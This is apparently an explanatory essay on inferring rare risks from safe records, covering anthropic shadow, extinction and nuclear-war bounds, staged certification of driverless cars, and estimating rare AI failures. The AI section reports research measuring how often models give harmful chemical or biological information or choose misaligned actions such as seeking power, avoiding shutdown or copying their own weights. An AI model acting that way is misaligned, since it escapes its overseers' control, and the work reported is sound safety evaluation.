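2. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it never does. Silence is more likely when there are few heads. But Jacob already knows how many heads there were, and once he knows that, the coin's bias makes no difference to the chance of silence. His estimate should stay the same.
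3. Jill lives on Mars and studies eruptions on Earth, any of which could have ended life there. An eruption is like heads, and a fatal eruption is like a bark. She should estimate the chance of an eruption from the frequency she observes.
4. Jack lives on Earth and has the same records as Jill. She could have discovered that Earth was dead and he could not, but they have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

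The only thing Jack knows that Jill does not is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be more likely at one eruption rate than another.

The factor of 5.5 is correct arithmetic, but Thomas thinks it answers a different question. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2 per period, and that none had been fatal, he should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11. It does not follow that finding eruptions in 1 period out of 11 means the chance is 1 in 2. Suppose that life has lasted 11 periods with one eruption, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life:

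| | If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 | If it is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But the first row favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1, because life would hardly ever last that long at the higher risk. Together they favour the lower risk by 72 to 1, the same ratio that one head in 11 flips would give for a coin.

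Survivors will always observe a frequency of zero for an event that kills everyone. Thomas agrees that zero is probably too low an estimate, but so is an estimate of zero for the chance of heads after a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The rule of three deals with this in both cases. He also thinks that Tegmark and Bostrom discarded good evidence. Their method puts the average time between disasters at 2.5 billion years or more, at 95% confidence. Treating the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as an ordinary clean record raises that minimum to about 4.5 billion years.

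### Which assumptions about observers matter?

If the argument has a weak point, it is the step from the dog to Mars, because fatal eruptions, unlike barking, change how many people ever live. Thomas assumes that Jill, knowing who she is, should be 10% confident of an eruption that has a 10% chance of happening. A rival approach applies the known chances from the standpoint of someone who knows that they exist but not who or when they are. The two approaches can give different answers when the number of people depends on the outcome. Thomas prefers his own because he doesn't think ordinary reasoning about a coin should depend on how many people the coin affects.

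Philosophers have two well-known rules for such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in a chosen group, the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they treat worlds with more observers as proportionally more likely. Neither rule produces a shadow in the simplest case. Trammell, commenting on an online forum where Rose (2024) had shared Thomas's paper, gave an example in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and the world lasts at most two years. For someone alive in the second year, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, as ordinary updating does.

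An anthropic shadow does appear if people compare themselves only with others at the same point in history. Everyone alive in the second year has survived the first, so under this comparison their survival gives them no evidence about the risk. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already found that the argument needs this narrow reference class and a large number of inhabited planets. It is plausible enough that many planets are inhabited, but the reference class is harder to defend because it has to include aliens, and nobody knows what "the same point in history" means for them.

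In another reply to Thomas, Lukas Finnveden showed that with two planets the self-sampling assumption gives 38.5% in Trammell's example, slightly more than the 35.7% from the self-indication assumption. Trammell traced the difference to the doomsday argument, which is a separate argument that humanity's future is probably short because we would otherwise be surprisingly early in its history. Finnveden accepted this but still thought a narrow enough reference class would probably produce a real anthropic shadow.

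Will Howard objected that survivors will always believe they are safe, whether or not they are. In his example, a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. After many safe draws, the player must choose between another draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Anyone who survives that long will trust the jar, even if it is dangerous. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game, because players with dangerous jars rarely survive that long. Suppose 500 players have jars that are 20% red and 500 have jars that are 1% red. After 20 draws, about 6 of the first group and 409 of the second are alive, so the survivors are right to draw again. But if every jar were 20% red, the survivors would merely have been lucky, like the dangerous operators that lasted ten years.

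Crisford makes a similar point with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Anyone who thinks that survival is uninformative should be willing to switch guns for the next round. But a player who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for one who plans to keep the same gun. Jonas Moss first defended the anthropic shadow against this example but later withdrew his arguments.

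Thomas's case looks much stronger, at least for risks to our own planet. It does not justify the same confidence about other planets, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has stayed habitable. Earth's long survival is therefore poor evidence that planets in general are safe.

### 200,000 years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat the survival of our species as a zero-event record. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). They look for the values of *μ* at which this chance falls to 10%, for a moderately confident bound, and to one in a million, for a very cautious one. The answer depends on when they start counting:

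| Starting point | Years survived | Bound at 10% | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The usual 95% upper confidence bound from 200,000 years would be about 1 in 67,000 per year. The last row needs care because, although the genus survived those two million years, several human species like ours died out.

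The three researchers then checked whether observer selection could have made the record misleading. Early humans could not date fossils, so perhaps only a species that had already lasted a long time could do this study. The researchers modelled in four ways how long a species takes to develop this ability. In the simplest model, the ability appears by chance at a constant rate. Even if it normally took billions of years to appear, the bounds would rise by less than a factor of two. A long history is still evidence against a high risk, because if species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that learned to study their past would have done so within about 1,000 years and would find a short history behind them.

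Humanity's survival record is useless as evidence about extinction risk only if science takes a fixed or nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humans would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving 200,000 years (they give 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts that humans could have survived against such odds should also accept some small chance of science developing early. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

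Thomas thinks this correction was unnecessary. It takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including this evidence restores the original bounds, however long humans needed to become observers, even in the fixed-time model.

Other evidence fits the bounds. The fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Fossil estimates of the extinction rate for mammals go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is also well within the cautious bound. Large volcanic eruptions may happen more often, about every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most would probably not threaten humanity as a whole. Ćirković and his co-authors thought that the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, might have cut humanity to about 1,000 people. Later archaeological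 work found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

These bounds don't cover dangers that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for only about 81 of the 200,000 years. President Kennedy thought that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that even if only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, his lower figure would put the risk of extinction that year at 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on the yearly risk from natural causes. Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse, for example when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local.

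### 81 years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. If each year since then had carried the same independent risk, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 3.7% a year. Lower risks are easily compatible with the record, including some that would be alarming if they continued:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a nuclear war | Chance of a war in the next 50 years |
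|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |

The record is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%, so it does little to settle which figure is closer to the truth. Observer selection hardly matters, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who knew what had happened. Even in the model of Ćirković and colleagues, the overconfidence factor is about 1.001 for an event that humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving.

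The assumption of a constant risk is a bigger problem. Until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, only one country had nuclear weapons. Since then arsenals, warning systems and the number of nuclear states have all changed, and a few weeks of crisis may have carried more risk than decades of calm. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk was 0.1% in each of 78 calm years and 30% in each of three crisis years. The chance of no war would be 32%, and the average risk would be 1.2% a year. That average is 12 times too high for a calm year and 25 times too low for a crisis year.

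The years were not independent either, because events in one year changed the risk in the next. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link to help prevent another. A crisis that ends safely can also make leaders bolder in the next one. The 3.7% figure is therefore an upper bound only on the average risk since 1945 and may not hold for next year.

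### Deterrence or luck?

People who credit deterrence think the yearly risk of nuclear war was low because leaders knew that one would destroy their own countries. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was a prominent defender of this view. Its supporters can cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides came close to war, saw the danger and made concessions.

Others think luck played a larger part. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear crises, argues that scholars and officials overestimate how well leaders controlled them. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, warns that even a small yearly risk makes a war likely in the long run, and he has called for formal risk analysis based on crises and other partial failures of deterrence. The Cuban crisis also supports their view. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that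 it carried a nuclear torpedo, so leaders can hardly have been managing that danger.

False alarms are another worry, because fear of retaliation cannot restrain a leader who believes the enemy has already fired. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds, according to Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, and treated the report as false. His reasoning depended partly on deterrence, since it would make no sense to start a war with five missiles when the other side could answer with thousands. But it was also lucky that the faulty system reported five missiles instead of several hundred, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

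Close calls are *precursors*, and they would be more useful than the count of peaceful years if anyone knew how likely each was to end in war. Kennedy's estimate was a judgment made under great strain, but the peaceful outcome does not refute it, because a crisis with a one-in-three chance of war ends peacefully two times out of three. Even if every other year since 1945 had carried no risk, his odds for 1962 alone would average out to a risk of 0.4% to 0.6% a year. After ten independent close calls without a war, the chance that the next one ends in war could still be as high as 26%. A complete list of close calls would help, but governments keep many nuclear accidents and false alarms secret.

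## When does a safe record justify wider use?

People who introduce a new machine can choose how much to use it next and collect more data as they go, whereas nobody can rerun the Cold War. If regulators refused every aircraft or car without a long safe record, none could ever build one. Waiting can also cause harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, cites a model by the research organisation RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument assumes the cars are already slightly safer than human drivers, which someone has to show first.

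A safe record also supports modest claims much better than sweeping ones. With a uniform prior on the chance of failure per trip, a system that has made 1,000 safe trips has a 91% chance of making another 100 safely, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of making another billion. Deciding what to do for the next few months requires only the more modest kind of claim.

### How far ahead a record reaches

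*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a method, based on conservative Bayesian inference, for expanding use in stages.

1. Choose an acceptable risk for the next stage, such as a 5% chance of any mishap.
2. State the prior confidence, *P*, that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Here it is 92%.
3. Use the system on a small scale and count how much use it completes without a mishap.
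4. Suppose that the system does have a fault, and find the mishap rate that makes the next stage most dangerous, which is neither very high nor very low.
5. Find the largest amount of future use for which the risk stays acceptable even at that rate. This is the *confidence horizon*.

If *s* is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the safe record, and the next stage is *k* times as long as that record, the chance of a mishap in the next stage is

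(1 − *P*) × *s* × (1 − *s*ᵏ) ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*]

When *k* is 5, the worst value of *s* is about 0.70. With *P* at 92%, the chance of a mishap is then 4.8%, just inside the limit, so the confidence horizon is five times the past use. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence needed for other horizons:

| Future use as a multiple of past use | Prior confidence needed for a 5% risk | Prior confidence needed for a 1% risk |
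|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |

For a long horizon, the record adds almost nothing to what people believed beforehand. Bishop and colleagues write that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". The horizon a record can justify shrinks quickly when people accept less risk. With 92% prior confidence and a 1% limit on risk, the horizon is about 0.4 times the past use.

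The 5% applies to one stage, and there may be many. But a system without faults never has a mishap of this kind, so the total risk over all the stages can't exceed the initial 8% probability that the system has faults.

### Turning use into months

For a fleet of constant size, two safe months support the next ten. If a factory keeps adding vehicles, the fleet uses up its horizon sooner. When it adds them at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. After *t* months, the horizon *h* in months therefore satisfies

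(*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1) × *t*²

*h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

When *k* is 5, *h* is about 1.45*t*, so a year of safe operation supports operating for roughly another 17 months. The production rate does not matter as long as it stays constant. If the factory doubled its output after five years, the horizon would drop from 7.2 years to 5.8.

One of their examples is a fleet of simple vehicles for a controlled site, such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With the figures above, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon is about 15 months. Slower growth gives the operator more time to find a problem while few vehicles have it.

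### When the formulas hold

The calculation depends on several conditions:

- The system and the way people use it do not change.
- Mishaps on different trips are independent, and future trips have the same mix of circumstances as past ones. Summer driving is not a fair sample of winter driving, and one test car can't sample every region where a fleet will drive.
- There has been no mishap. A single one proves that the system has a fault, and confidence drops to zero.
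- People care about whether any mishap happens. If some are inevitable and the question is how many, they need a different calculation.
- The prior confidence is justified. Bishop and colleagues recall that early shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive checking.

These conditions are plausible for a driverless truck in a mine but much harder to meet for a driverless car on public roads, because the car's software is too complex for anyone to be confident that it has no faults.

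An assessor of such a car can instead state how confident they already are that its accident rate is below some small limit. Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% risk in the test period. Then *k* is 3, so the driving done so far supports three times as much further driving. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, one test car in the first month supports three cars in the second, and those support nine in the third. By the end of the third month the total is 13 vehicle-months, which supports 39 more, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. The approximation works for about the first 100 vehicle-months. In much longer use, accidents at the assumed limit would no longer be negligible, and the assessor would need stronger evidence, such as results from simulated driving.

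### Aircraft certified in stages

Aviation may already work in a similar way. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft could make 100 million to a billion flights in total, while tests before certification might provide only 1,000.

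One proposal is that certifiers initially need enough confidence in safety only for the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those flights are safe, they support confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet. If each stage added five times as many flights as had been flown before it, the total would grow sixfold per stage, and seven stages would take it from 1,000 flights to more than 100 million.

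Both methods use the same worst-case calculation, but Rushby and colleagues mainly wanted to explain existing practice. On their account, the checks that software standards require give people confidence that the software has no faults, and a record of safe flying limits how large the risk can be if it does. They planned to test this by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems might ever fail because of a particular kind of error, and by counting the systems in service that had never failed this way. Until someone justifies the prior confidence in this way, the account shows only that certification could be reasonable.

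Even a design that meets the official target can still have a catastrophic failure during its fleet's lifetime. Aviation rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 100 million hours, and the chance of at least one such failure is about 10%. For 10,000 aircraft it is 63%. After a failure, investigators have to decide whether the design met the limit and was unlucky, or whether its failure rate was too high all along and chance had hidden this.

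Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. At the death rate in RAND's study, 1.09 per 100 million miles, that much driving would kill about 35,000 people. If cars were a hundred times safer, it would still kill about 350 a year.

### How many miles does a driverless car need?

RAND calculated that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the human death rate.

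Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine how much prior confidence could reduce this figure in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. An assessor who is 90% sure before road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

In the first case, the road test only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. The assessor needs a separate reason for the initial 90%, such as a simple backup system that brakes for obstacles and that engineers can check thoroughly. Without such a reason, the 206-million-mile reduction in testing rests only on an assumption.

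If there is one death, the ordinary calculation requires about 435 million miles. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the requirement with 90% prior confidence rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The formula rests on the pessimistic assumption that a good car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

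| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The claim about injuries is well supported. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a gap far too large to be chance. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the count was about three instead of 58. That is also strong evidence, though the true count could be higher because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

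Peer-reviewed studies of shorter records found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. A second study covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that this second study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo's own researchers did the studies, but they used crash reports that companies must file with the regulator, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can check it.

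Insurance claims are another check on a safety record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

Waymo's record does not support a separate claim about deaths. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's test, but the test also requires that there be no deaths, and Waymo publishes no separate count of them. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

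Anyone counting deaths must also decide which ones to include. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's crash totals include crashes regardless of fault, so they would include a case like this, but a study of accidents caused by the driving software might leave it out.

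A lower injury rate is some evidence of a lower death rate, but the two may not fall by the same proportion. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 96% lower than human drivers' at intersections but only 48% lower for rear-end crashes, so the effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging if the simulations are realistic.

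These comparisons apply only to particular roads. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

### A new city or a new version

Waymo is preparing to carry passengers in Denver, London and Singapore, and is testing its software on a new model of car. Its existing record should give some evidence of how safely it will drive in those cities and with that model, but how much evidence is an open question.

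Across the five areas, Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles. Waymo has been safer than human drivers in every area so far, but nobody could have predicted the size of its advantage in one city from that in another.

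Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a record carries over. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, which is just enough there for an assessor with 90% prior confidence. The number of new miles needed in a second city depends on how sure the assessor is that the car will be no more dangerous there:

| Confidence that the car is no worse in the new city | Further miles needed without a death |
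|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles of driving. In the worst case, the car is almost perfect in the first city and just below standard in the second, so more miles in the first cannot remove the doubt about the second. At 80% confidence, the formula requires at least about 160 million miles in the second city, however long the record in the first.

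The second city needs more miles than the first because the assessor began in the first city with a strong belief about the car itself, but begins in the second with a weaker belief about how the two cities compare. If the evidence from design and testing applies equally well to the second city, the assessor can start from that evidence again, and 69 million miles will be enough.

The same calculation applies to new software. Many updates improve a car, but an update can also fail to fix a fault or introduce a new one. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, later opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents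 happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the update.

This shows that a correction may fail. It does not prove that the new version was worse, because the fleet was growing and people may have reported more incidents once they knew about the problem. Waymo reported no collisions with the school buses, so its excellent injury record contained no warning of the fault. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes another recall, after several taxis had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

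Steady improvement does not by itself justify trusting the latest update. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve on average while some updates make it more dangerous. A forecast based on the trend would not reveal a bad update until failures began to appear. Companies also often measure progress by how rarely a human safety driver takes over, but drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass. As the software improves, they may also pay less attention, so takeovers could become rarer partly because drivers notice fewer dangers.

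Testing a new version before release gives better support for the claim that it is no worse than earlier versions. Engineers can run it through many simulated situations and repeat every test that earlier versions passed. For a new place, they can compare the conditions that matter for safety, such as weather, road works and traffic, with those where the system already operates.

A safe record can sometimes justify use in new conditions because those conditions are less demanding than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that stays in one city while the seasons change. It combines the earlier record with new driving, assuming that the car is no more likely to fail in the new season. That assumption may be reasonable when a car that has driven through an icy winter continues into spring, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to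 a car that enters winter having driven only in summer, however many miles it has completed.

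## What do uneventful AI conversations and tests show about rare failures?

If an AI model answers 10,000 test requests without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper confidence bound on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. The model could therefore fail up to 300 times per million requests, and large AI services receive far more than a million requests a day.

By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. It had about 700 million weekly users then, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Daily volume is probably well above 2.5 billion now. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported in July that the number of users had passed 1 billion,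 and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined.

Safety tests usually contain only hundreds to thousands of requests, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many failures would still be possible at 2.5 billion requests a day after a test that found none, if the test requests are a random sample of real ones.

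| Test requests without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7.5 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 750,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 7,500 |
| 7.5 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 |

The test in the last row would be as large as three days of ChatGPT's traffic. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a smaller test without failures cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from a rate 10 billion times lower. To estimate such rates, researchers need more information from each test than whether the model passed.

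### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A query that gets a safe answer in a test may still have a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a billion chance of producing a harmful one, and the difference matters when people send billions of queries.

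Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high the highest one will be as the number of queries grows. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It shows that the largest values in samples from many different distributions tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution, and make a forecast in four steps:

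1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

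On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
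|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Testers who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but the worst query out of 100,000 would produce it about once in every 60 tries.

The case for the Gumbel pattern is partly an analogy. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it with more computing power, and searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove that it holds, so the method depends on how well its forecasts match real results.

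### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test misuse, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely several versions of Anthropic's Claude were to reveal a particular piece of harmful information. They also tested misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. These queries varied in their system prompt, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job, such as medical assistant.

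The forecasts were made from 100 to 1,000 queries and mostly checked against 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation for a single worst query was to nearly 1,000 times as many queries. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, so "10×" means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

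| Quantity forecast | Error from the top ten | Error from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47× | 235× |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6× | 4,500× |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19× | 330× |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that trigger one | 11× | 12,500× |

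The third row matters because the total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

An average error of 47× is large, but these probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error fell from about 105× in tests with 100 queries to about 22× in tests with 1,000. Most of the misuse experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the average error was only about 1.5×.

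The forecasts of the highest misuse probability were too low 34% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wastes auditing effort. Forecasts from ten queries also depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test, and a small test may miss the extreme cases that determine the slope.

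The evidence has two larger gaps. Going from 1,000 test queries to 2.5 billion means extrapolating across more than six orders of magnitude, about twice as many as Jones and colleagues could check. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they did not test how well the method works when users start asking for different things.

### Making rare failures easier to find

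Another approach is to make failures more common in the test and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing how much a single answer can miss. They gave small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safeguards, and compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers:

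| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 18% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. This method let them estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing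 no harmful answers. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack, and a second AI model to recognise the harmful answers.

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take some 10 million ordinary trials. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, learned which values caused mistakes, tested those values more often and adjusted the estimated failure rate to account for the oversampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer trials than ordinary sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9% but had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. However, the rates they measured were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and they left out cases where failures were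 too rare to find. The method helps testers measure failures they can already produce, but is much less useful for a failure that has never occurred.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If 10% of answers are moderately bad, 10% of those are worse and 10% of those are severe, the severe rate is 1 in 1,000, and a tester needs to estimate only the three larger fractions. At each stage, the method generates more prompts that still produce answers at least that bad. It needs no access to a model's internals, and it produced extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 trials. However, a mathematical rule assembles the prompts from fragments of words, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often real users would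 see the failure.

### Why requests are not independent trials

In the table of clean tests at the start, each request counts as a separate trial with the same risk. Real requests differ in at least three ways, and each difference changes how much exposure a clean record contains.

Many requests are nearly the same. Kim and colleagues found that 82% of one model's failures on one type of maths problem involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. A thousand tests that never used 2/7 would have missed most of the risk. When similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, statisticians can estimate how many independent trials they are worth:

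*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of requests, *m* is the number in each group of similar prompts, and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. For 10,000 clean requests in 100 groups of 100, this gives:

| Correlation within groups | Independent trials they are worth | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
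| 1 | 100 | 3% |

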